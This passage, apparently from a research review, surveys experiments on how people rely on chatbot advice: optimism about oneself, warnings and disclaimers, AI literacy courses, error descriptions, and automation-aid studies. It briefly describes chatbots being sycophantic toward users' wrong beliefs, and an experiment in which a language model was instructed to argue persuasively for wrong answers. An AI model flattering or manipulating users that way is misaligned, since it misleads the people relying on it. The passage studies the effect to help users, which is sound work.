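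The four-point overestimates in the second study are weaker evidence. They show absolute overestimation, because participants were estimating their own scores and not comparing themselves with other people. They may not even show much optimism about oneself. Participants in the first study thought ChatGPT alone would have scored higher than they had with its help. Anyone who copied its answers and believed it had got 17.7 right would have overestimated her own score by about four points without thinking highly of herself. Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in questions and accepting the answers. Overrating ChatGPT cannot explain the ranks, though, because everyone used the same chatbot.

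Participants' confidence in individual answers was not much more accurate. They rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 on average when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Their discrimination score, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), but the study did not find this pattern among those who reported more skill at evaluating AI critically.

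The results also do not show that overestimating themselves made people accept wrong answers. Participants in the first study scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did alone, so on average their own contributions did not improve on its answers. People who overrate themselves can also rely on AI too little, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). They also report that participants who underestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better, so accurate self-knowledge did not guarantee the best use of advice.

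### Using AI more than people say they would

People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, led from Stanford University, with a total of 2,691 people. The studies used 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or writing a thank-you message. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available just below the answer box.

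The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, and the second used it for 47%. The difference was larger for the easier tasks (20% against 38%). On five tasks, including the sum, an average of 2.3% of people said they would prefer to use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those doing the tasks used it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their AI use, but they compared groups of different people, so the comparison cannot show that any individual misjudged their own use. The question was also about preference, which is not quite a prediction, since a person may prefer to do a sum alone and still expect to use a chatbot if one is available. The researchers also counted anyone who typed even one prompt as using AI, including people who were only curious or checking an answer they already had.

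The evidence on time is stronger. In the second study, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task. Those who used it were only 7.5 seconds faster on average, which was not statistically significant, and they were 10 seconds slower on the easier tasks. Writing the prompt took longer than reading the reply. People estimated their time without AI quite well (99 seconds against an actual 93.7), but with AI they took twice as long as they had expected.

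Participants overestimated both how fast they would be with AI and how much mental effort the tasks would take without it. People who were too optimistic about their own abilities would more likely have expected the tasks to be easy.

Yu and colleagues cannot show comparative optimism because they did not ask how often other people would use AI or how much time it would save them. One comparison condition mentioned "another participant", but only to ask how much time that person's help would save. People may underestimate everyone's use of AI, as the American survey in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* suggests, in which case there would be no gap between their estimates for themselves and for others.

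The studies also measured reliance in general, not overreliance. A person who uses a chatbot to add two numbers may waste ten seconds and still get the right answer. In the second study, the researchers excluded fewer wrong or poor answers from people using AI (2.3%) than from people working alone (4.7%), so using AI may have improved answers, which the timings did not measure.

Habit may explain some of the AI use. In the third study, the researchers required some people to use AI for two tasks. These people then chose it for 44.5% of the next two, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The effect appeared within minutes, and it is not clear how long it lasts.

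### Why people may accept errors without being optimistic

Several explanations of overreliance don't assume that people hold mistaken beliefs about themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for one of them, effort. It reports the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports and decided whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

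To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type accepted more of the wrong figures. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the extra work alone increased overreliance, and differences in optimism between the groups cannot explain the result.

The typing requirement did not make people less accurate, however. Participants who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. This small difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The typing requirement therefore increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, the opposite of what the warning did for User B in the earlier example. A researcher who counted only uncorrected errors would have missed the reduction in underreliance.

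The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the evidence on effort, because Beck and colleagues measured attitudes without changing them, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect their accuracy. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough errors to be more accurate overall.

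Knowledge made a much larger difference than effort. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two mixed-up digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate participants did not help, and it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already trying hard and that the task itself limited them, although they add that the bonus may have been too small.

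The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show why following an AI can be reasonable for someone who knows little about the subject. After judging the AI's answer, participants gave their own, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They would have done slightly better by always choosing the AI's answer. In the formula for a user's expected score, their *r*, the chance of correcting a wrong answer after rejecting it, was too low for scepticism to help.

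Fluent text can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Participants were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure", which is sensible if the wording matches the model's chance of being right. But they were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of certainty. People who mistake length for accuracy may trust a long answer given to a friend as much as one given to them.

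The student with the literature review probably knows enough to catch an invented reference, since she can search for the title. But the effort of checking and the fluency of the text could each lead her to leave one in place, even if she thought she was as likely as her classmates to miss it.

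## Experiments that warn or teach users about AI errors

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A user may already believe this in general, as the student with the literature review does. The notice helps her only if she also comes to doubt the reference in front of her, looks it up, drops it if it is false and keeps it if it is real. Researchers have tested similar notices, longer warnings and courses about AI, but most of their experiments measured only one or two of these steps.

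*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to get something done, and separates scepticism, verification and reliance. It defines scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking, and verification as checking it against another source, which a user may do without finding the error. All 18 studies in its overview examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a warning fails to change reliance, it is therefore usually unclear whether users never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Scepticism in this sense concerns a particular response, so it is closer to a personal belief than to a general one, and a questionnaire about trust in AI does not measure it.

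### Warnings that lower trust in AI

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 American adults to compare the usual one-line notice with much fuller information about the risks of asking chatbots about health. A baseline group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly, and gave an example health conversation, explaining why the chatbot's reply might be inappropriate.

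The five conditions were a baseline and four versions of the cards. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such problems, for instance by generating text from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

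| Comparison | Trust | Confidence about when to rely |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, against the one-line notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health risks, against general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| With an account of the causes, against without | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

On a scale from 1 to 5, mean trust was 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had seen any cards. Confidence about when to rely on AI stayed high in every group, at nearly 4 out of 5. Many participants wrote in comments that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

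The effects differed with AI literacy, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two factual questions. In the baseline group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among these people, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only people with high literacy became more confident about when to rely on AI. Zhou and colleagues ran ten tests of this kind, so the difference in trust (p = 0.033) might be due to chance, while the difference in confidence (p = 0.001) is less likely to be. Confidence tended to fall among people who do not enjoy analytical thinking.

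Zhou and colleagues see the cards as a way to correct misplaced trust. That is plausible, but they measured only attitudes. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers, and the researchers had no record of how often a chatbot is right about such questions. Lower trust among less informed participants is better calibrated only if the better informed had judged the chatbot correctly. There was some sign that the effect was selective, since the cards reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship. However, a preference for one tool over another does not show that people can tell which answers are wrong.

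The written comments also give some direct evidence of a self-other gap. One participant wrote that none of the risks were "of large concern to me personally", because they knew about the risks, but that they were concerned for other people. Another attributed the bad examples to the version of the chatbot, since they paid $20 a month for theirs. Fewer people recognised that the risks could apply to them too. Zhou and colleagues did not count these comments or ask for separate ratings of oneself and others, so the size of the gap is unknown. But the comments show how a reader can accept that every card is true in general and still feel exempt, much as the impersonal impact hypothesis would predict.

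*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports that lower trust in AI-generated information did not reliably protect people from a particular false text. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article defending trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the text. Some participants first read a passage, called an inoculation, on why AI can produce biased or invented information. All participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

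The inoculation lowered trust in both experiments, but did not reliably lower agreement in either. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own notice changed neither trust nor agreement. In the second, the article cited invented experts and statistics, and the inoculation warned about both. Agreement fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could be a small benefit or chance (p = 0.071).

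A correction placed after the article lowered agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, somewhat more than the inoculation did, though the difference between the two was not reliable. The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory. Among people who received both the inoculation and the correction, agreement was not reliably higher than among people who had never seen the misleading article.

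Spearing and colleagues suggest that inoculated readers distrusted the source but knew too little economics to find the flaws. However, participants in these experiments had not asked ChatGPT for anything, and agreement with an economic theory is partly a political opinion. The researchers also had no accurate article on the theory for comparison, so they could not tell whether a fall in agreement meant that readers were better at telling accurate articles from inaccurate ones or that they doubted everything.

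### Warnings and the use of advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. The explanation always argued that the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct. The half who saw the notice prominently displayed with the explanation changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for the others.

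The title claims more than the experiment showed. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not making a mistake. The experiment therefore measured reliance and could not show whether the notice reduced overreliance. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with the notice either halving or doubling the odds of switching. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the notice were slightly more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the notice prompted some thought without changing any decisions.

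Stronger language does not seem to help either. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate as the task went on. Calling on participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, even though the worsening advice should have made distrust useful.

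### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an unstated answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested how 400 American participants used good and bad advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographed jars. They answered first alone and again after reading the advice, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers prepared right and wrong advice for the logic questions and used them equally often. For the jars, they used five levels of advice, from far too low to far too high.

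One group received the plain advice and an explanation. The other three received it in one of these forms:

- **Disclaimer.** The advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the specific problem.
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability when it wrote them.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice contained the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work it out. For the jars, they had to do the last step of the calculation.

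Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, because a participant who already agreed with the advice had no decision to make. They counted advice as good if following it would have improved the answer. In the table, any movement towards the advice on the jars counts as following it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

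| Task and form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38%* |
| Logic, implicit answer | 58% | 37%* |
| Jars, plain advice | 91% | 85% |
| Jars, disclaimer | 91% | 78% |
| Jars, highlighting | 93% | 77% |
| Jars, implicit answer | 67%* | 57%* |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer clearly reduced overreliance. They also reduced how often people followed good advice, but not significantly. On the jars, the implicit answer reduced reliance on good and bad advice by about the same amount, as the warning did for User B in the earlier example. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants did not think the calculation was worth the effort and kept their own estimate.

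The disclaimer on the logic questions was the only intervention that improved discrimination between good and bad advice. Participants were 1.2 times as likely to follow good advice as bad with plain advice, and 1.6 times as likely with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the result is one of 36 comparisons with plain advice, is based on two logic questions, and did not recur in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also expect that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

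Even this improvement would be too small for scepticism to raise users' accuracy with a more accurate AI. In the earlier example, where the AI was right 80% of the time, a user had to be more than eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for scepticism to help. Bo and colleagues' participants were 1.3 times as likely with plain advice and 1.9 times as likely with the disclaimer. In the experiment, their accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it, but someone who copied every AI answer would have scored about 50%. None of the three interventions reliably changed final accuracy on either task.

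Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, though among the separate groups this difference was significant only with highlighting. With the disclaimer, though, people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than people who followed good advice. On the jars, only the implicit answer led to larger gains in confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones. Participants found all three versions less helpful than plain advice, and those who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate. From these ratings alone, a designer might have concluded that highlighting was the best warning, because it made people most critical of the AI.

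### Telling users where a system fails

A general warning may lead a user to demand more evidence before she accepts an answer, but it gives her no evidence about which answers are wrong, because it applies equally to all of them. A targeted description, such as "this chatbot often invents references", gives her such evidence.

Suppose a student gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them wrong, and has time to check 20 reliably. Twenty of the answers are references, of which 12 are false, and the other 80 answers contain 8 errors. After a general warning, she might check 20 answers at random and expect to find 4 errors. If she knows that references are wrong most often, she can check those and find 12. If she can repair half of the errors she finds, she can expect to have 82 right answers after the random checks and 86 after checking the references.

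She still has to check the references. If she rejected all 20, she would lose 8 real ones and fix 6 false ones, and her score would fall from 80 to 78. Targeted information helps her distinguish between kinds of answers, but she has to verify answers of the same kind to tell which are right. A general warning can also help if it reminds her to use a skill she already has. This may be why Bo and colleagues' disclaimer worked on the logic questions, where participants could reread the argument, but not on the jars, where they could only guess the number of hidden beans.

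Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the idea in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, before chatbots were in wide use. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the same AI with descriptions of its weak points. Both groups with the AI learned that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% and 20% of items in two difficult categories, such as two similar species of woodpecker. For each difficult item, the third group also saw the AI's accuracy on items of that type.

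People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. Adding the descriptions to the AI did not significantly change overall accuracy in any task. These results do not fully support Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains.

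The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people with no AI, while those who also saw the description did as well as people working alone. For the reviews, the descriptions did not help people correct the AI's errors. This is surprising because each review was either real or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and scored 80%. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People with the descriptions did seem to follow the AI more on ordinary reviews, where it was usually right, and most of their gain came from those reviews.

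In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again, but some people used its answers better. Zhou and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues both found that people's trust fell, but neither showed that people used answers better.

Teaching people where a system fails is useful only if its errors form patterns that they can learn. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which patterns are worth teaching:

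- coverage = wrong answers of this kind ÷ all the model's wrong answers
- error ratio = wrong answers of this kind ÷ right answers of this kind

In the student's case, references have a coverage of 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and an error ratio of 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. A kind of question with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio produces too many false alarms. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such weak points, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. If better models make more scattered errors, users will learn less from a short list of weak points, though results from two old models do not establish a trend.

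In an earlier study, from 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail on multiple-choice questions, but this did not improve their accuracy when using the model. Stringham and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The automatic method for finding the model's weak points may have described them poorly. People may also have correctly recognised that they shouldn't use the model for a question but still been unable to answer it themselves, so their scores stayed the same.

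To test the second explanation, they asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of a set of questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But there was no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the improvement, and the participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some participants applied the lessons to the wrong questions. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Targeted information can therefore make people worse at telling which questions the AI will get wrong when they misjudge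 which questions the information covers.

A larger trial tested a simpler distinction, between more and less risky health questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed data from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Those who watched a short animation or looked at a set of images about using ChatGPT for health became less willing than the control group to ask it the riskier questions, but no less willing to ask the safer ones. This is more useful than a general fall in trust, but the trial measured only what people intended to ask, and the riskiness of a question doesn't determine whether a chatbot will answer it correctly.

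### Lessons in AI literacy

Courses in AI literacy usually combine general facts about how models work with advice on using them. Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) tested a text of this kind on high-school seniors, who were randomly assigned to read or not to read an explanation of how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

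More elaborate teaching can raise AI literacy scores without making people much better at recognising when AI is trying to persuade them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned by playing the part of a language model in training scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4), with clear gains on working with data and understanding AI concepts. The two groups hardly differed on recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42).

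Professionals can also be misled by AI errors, even after a long course on AI. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all of the physicians had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

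Training users can also reduce errors by changing what the AI produces. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people solved ranking problems about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting that was either general or about sycophancy. After the lesson, the assistant repeated fewer of the users' wrong rankings, so its advice improved. But errors from the conversation still appeared in its advice, and the improvement does not show that users had become better at judging that advice.

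The best results for literacy training come from a classroom study, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues' *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). At a French middle school, 76 students aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop, and 40 others did not. The students in the workshop learned why fluent answers can be wrong. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it on a chatbot, judging the reply and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Without telling the students, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, which made vague or incomplete replies likely.

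| What students did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop students were reliably less likely than the other students to accept poor prompts, while the difference for good prompts could be due to chance. This suggests they were better at telling poor prompts from good ones, although a direct test of whether the workshop had a larger effect on poor prompts was not significant. The other evidence is firmer. The workshop students' judgements of whether an answer was correct followed the quality of the prompt more closely, and they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer was probably inadequate. They also got modestly higher final scores.

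Clerc and colleagues could not assign students at random, because the workshop had to fit the school timetable. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less motivated than the rest, their absence would make the workshop group look better than it should. The researchers also did not test whether students looked up facts elsewhere, as the student with the literature review would need to do. Students' self-reported trust in ChatGPT and knowledge of its limits did not reliably predict how they handled its answers.

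## Experiments that let users see errors or change how answers appear

The French workshop combined explanation with practice, so either could have helped its students do better. An older experiment on an automated aid for running a spacecraft separated the two.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The aid could miss a fault and raise no alarm, or it could give a wrong diagnosis. Students could discover either failure by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

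The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during an hour of training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter made sure through feedback that they noticed. In the test afterward, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault. One student did not follow the instructions, which left 23 in the analysis.

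| Failure in the test | Students who had only heard the warning | Students who had also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The experienced students checked the readings more often while no alarm was showing (about 19 clicks a minute, against 14 for the other students). By the second missed fault, this difference had almost disappeared, apparently because the other students had learned from experiencing the first one what they had not learned from the warning.

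These percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but with so few people its true size could be much smaller. In training, the experienced group also saw the aid miss one fault in five, while the others heard only that failures might occur and then watched it succeed ten times. A warning that stated the failure rate might have worked better than the one Bahner and colleagues used.

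The students learned a narrow lesson. Meeting missed faults did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly, and when the system gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of each group followed it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but looked at the system no more often when no alarm was showing. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, but it can leave users unprepared for other kinds of error. If a chatbot once gave the student with the literature review an invented reference, she may start looking up references but still trust its summaries.

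Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the effect of an earlier wrong diagnosis on a larger group of 88 students. Again, all had heard a warning. For half, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then 5 or 20 correct ones before it failed again. Only 2 of these 44 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 for whom it was the first. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no reliable difference.

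After an early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply, then climbed back over the next hour and more as the aid kept being right, but their checking did not decline. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for students without an early failure. A researcher who had only the trust ratings might have concluded that the effect of the early failure was wearing off.

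Checking does not always catch an error, either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly say what the readings had shown when the researchers asked. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The student with the literature review could do the same if she opened the page for a reference, saw a plausible title and did not notice that the authors were different, and a researcher who measured checking by her clicks would still count it as a check.

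Neither paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the evidence covers only overreliance. But in this task students could tell whether the aid was right by checking properly, so more checking would not necessarily have led them to reject more correct diagnoses.

### Learning from a chatbot that is always wrong

Unlike a spacecraft aid that shows a diagnosis and a list of repairs, a chatbot can argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is by conversing with it.

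Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", a language model that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, participants could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer in the first experiment but not in the second. The instructions told everyone that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically.

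The fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer to it matched the assistant's.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback (123 students) | Without feedback (128 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how often people followed the fifth. With feedback, people relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong, but most still followed it.

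In the third, stricter experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the final question, they chose one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so any student who changed their mind was overrelying on it. About half of the students had conversations, with these results.

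| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so students without feedback again did not distinguish the two assistants. The other students, who saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer, changed their minds less often (6% to 25% of the time), which suggests that much of the harmful influence came from the arguments.

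Feedback protected students from the bad assistant but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one's mistakes. After seeing the good assistant proved right four times, two-thirds gave up an answer they had been almost sure of. They had some reason to, because on two of those occasions it had corrected a confident mistake they had made. From the feedback, students could learn how often the assistant was right, which is a reason to follow it in general, but not whether it was right this time. Most chatbots are much closer to the good assistant than to the bad one, so accurate feedback could increase their users' overreliance on the occasional wrong answer while reducing underreliance on the right ones.

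The experiments that varied whether the final answer was right give some evidence on whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first, students followed 82% of wrong answers and 76% of right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth, with American adults recruited online and a newer model, people followed 78% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across the combined experiments, people resisted wrong answers better if they had started out confident. When they started at 90% confidence, the assistant succeeded about 17 percentage points more often arguing for the truth than arguing against it. When they started at 50%, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

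Participants' stated views of the assistant were also more sensible than their behavior. In the first experiment, those who had talked to the always-wrong assistant rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. In the second, students without feedback noticed that it had been wrong more often than the helpful assistant, but they followed both equally.

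An assistant that always argues for the wrong answer is an extreme case. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they may have defended their answers less than they would in a decision that mattered to them. Jones and colleagues also told the model to persuade participants, while a chatbot that makes an error without being told to persuade may change its answer when a user objects.

### Why everyday use teaches so little

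Outside a laboratory, users aren't told the correct answer after each conversation, and Jones and colleagues give several reasons why they rarely find out. People ask about things they do not know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. When a job application fails, the chatbot's cover letter is only one of many possible causes. Some questions, such as those about history or a quarrel with a friend, never get a definite answer.

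The student with the literature review can check answers more easily than most users, because she can look up a reference in a minute. But even users who check may learn little if errors are rare. If a chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong and errors are independent, the chance that 30 checked answers contain no error is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The table shows this chance for other error rates, and the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

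| Error rate | Chance of no error in 30 checked answers | Checks needed for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 598 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |

These figures assume that checking a wrong answer always exposes the error. If checks expose only half of the errors, as a quick look might, the user of the 2% chatbot has a 74% chance of finding none in 30 checks. She would need about 300 checks, not 149, to be reasonably sure of finding one.

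Thirty answers without an error are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Such a run is quite likely if the error rate is 2%, but it is still possible, if unusual, at 9%. A user who has found no errors so far therefore can't tell which of these rates her system has.

This could produce a self-other gap even if users have no wish to feel safe. Suppose 1,000 students each check 30 answers from the same chatbot, which is wrong 2% of the time. About 545 of them find no errors in their own answers but hear about errors from the other 455. A student in the first group might conclude that she writes better prompts or asks easier questions, although the next answer she gets has the same 2% chance of being wrong as everyone else's. Weinstein's respondents similarly took the absence of a health problem so far as a sign that it would not come later.

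Planting errors in a practice session, as Bahner and colleagues did, lets users learn from errors when they would otherwise see few. A librarian could give students ten references from a chatbot, two of them false, and reveal the false ones after the students had chosen which to look up. But students who learned to expect two errors in ten would be too suspicious of a chatbot that makes two in a hundred, and if they simply rejected doubtful answers, they would lose many correct ones. The exercise does less harm if it teaches them to look up doubtful references, because they can then keep the ones that prove correct.

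### When people react too much to an error, and when too little

Some researchers worry more about the opposite problem, that people abandon a good system after one mistake. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* describes an experiment in which participants scheduled operating rooms with advice from either a computer or a human specialist. They reported equal trust in both at the start. After one piece of bad advice, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%.

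More recent evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they wrote, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding rules made it sensible to bid exactly what the chance was worth, so a risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90% of the time should have bid 45 cents.

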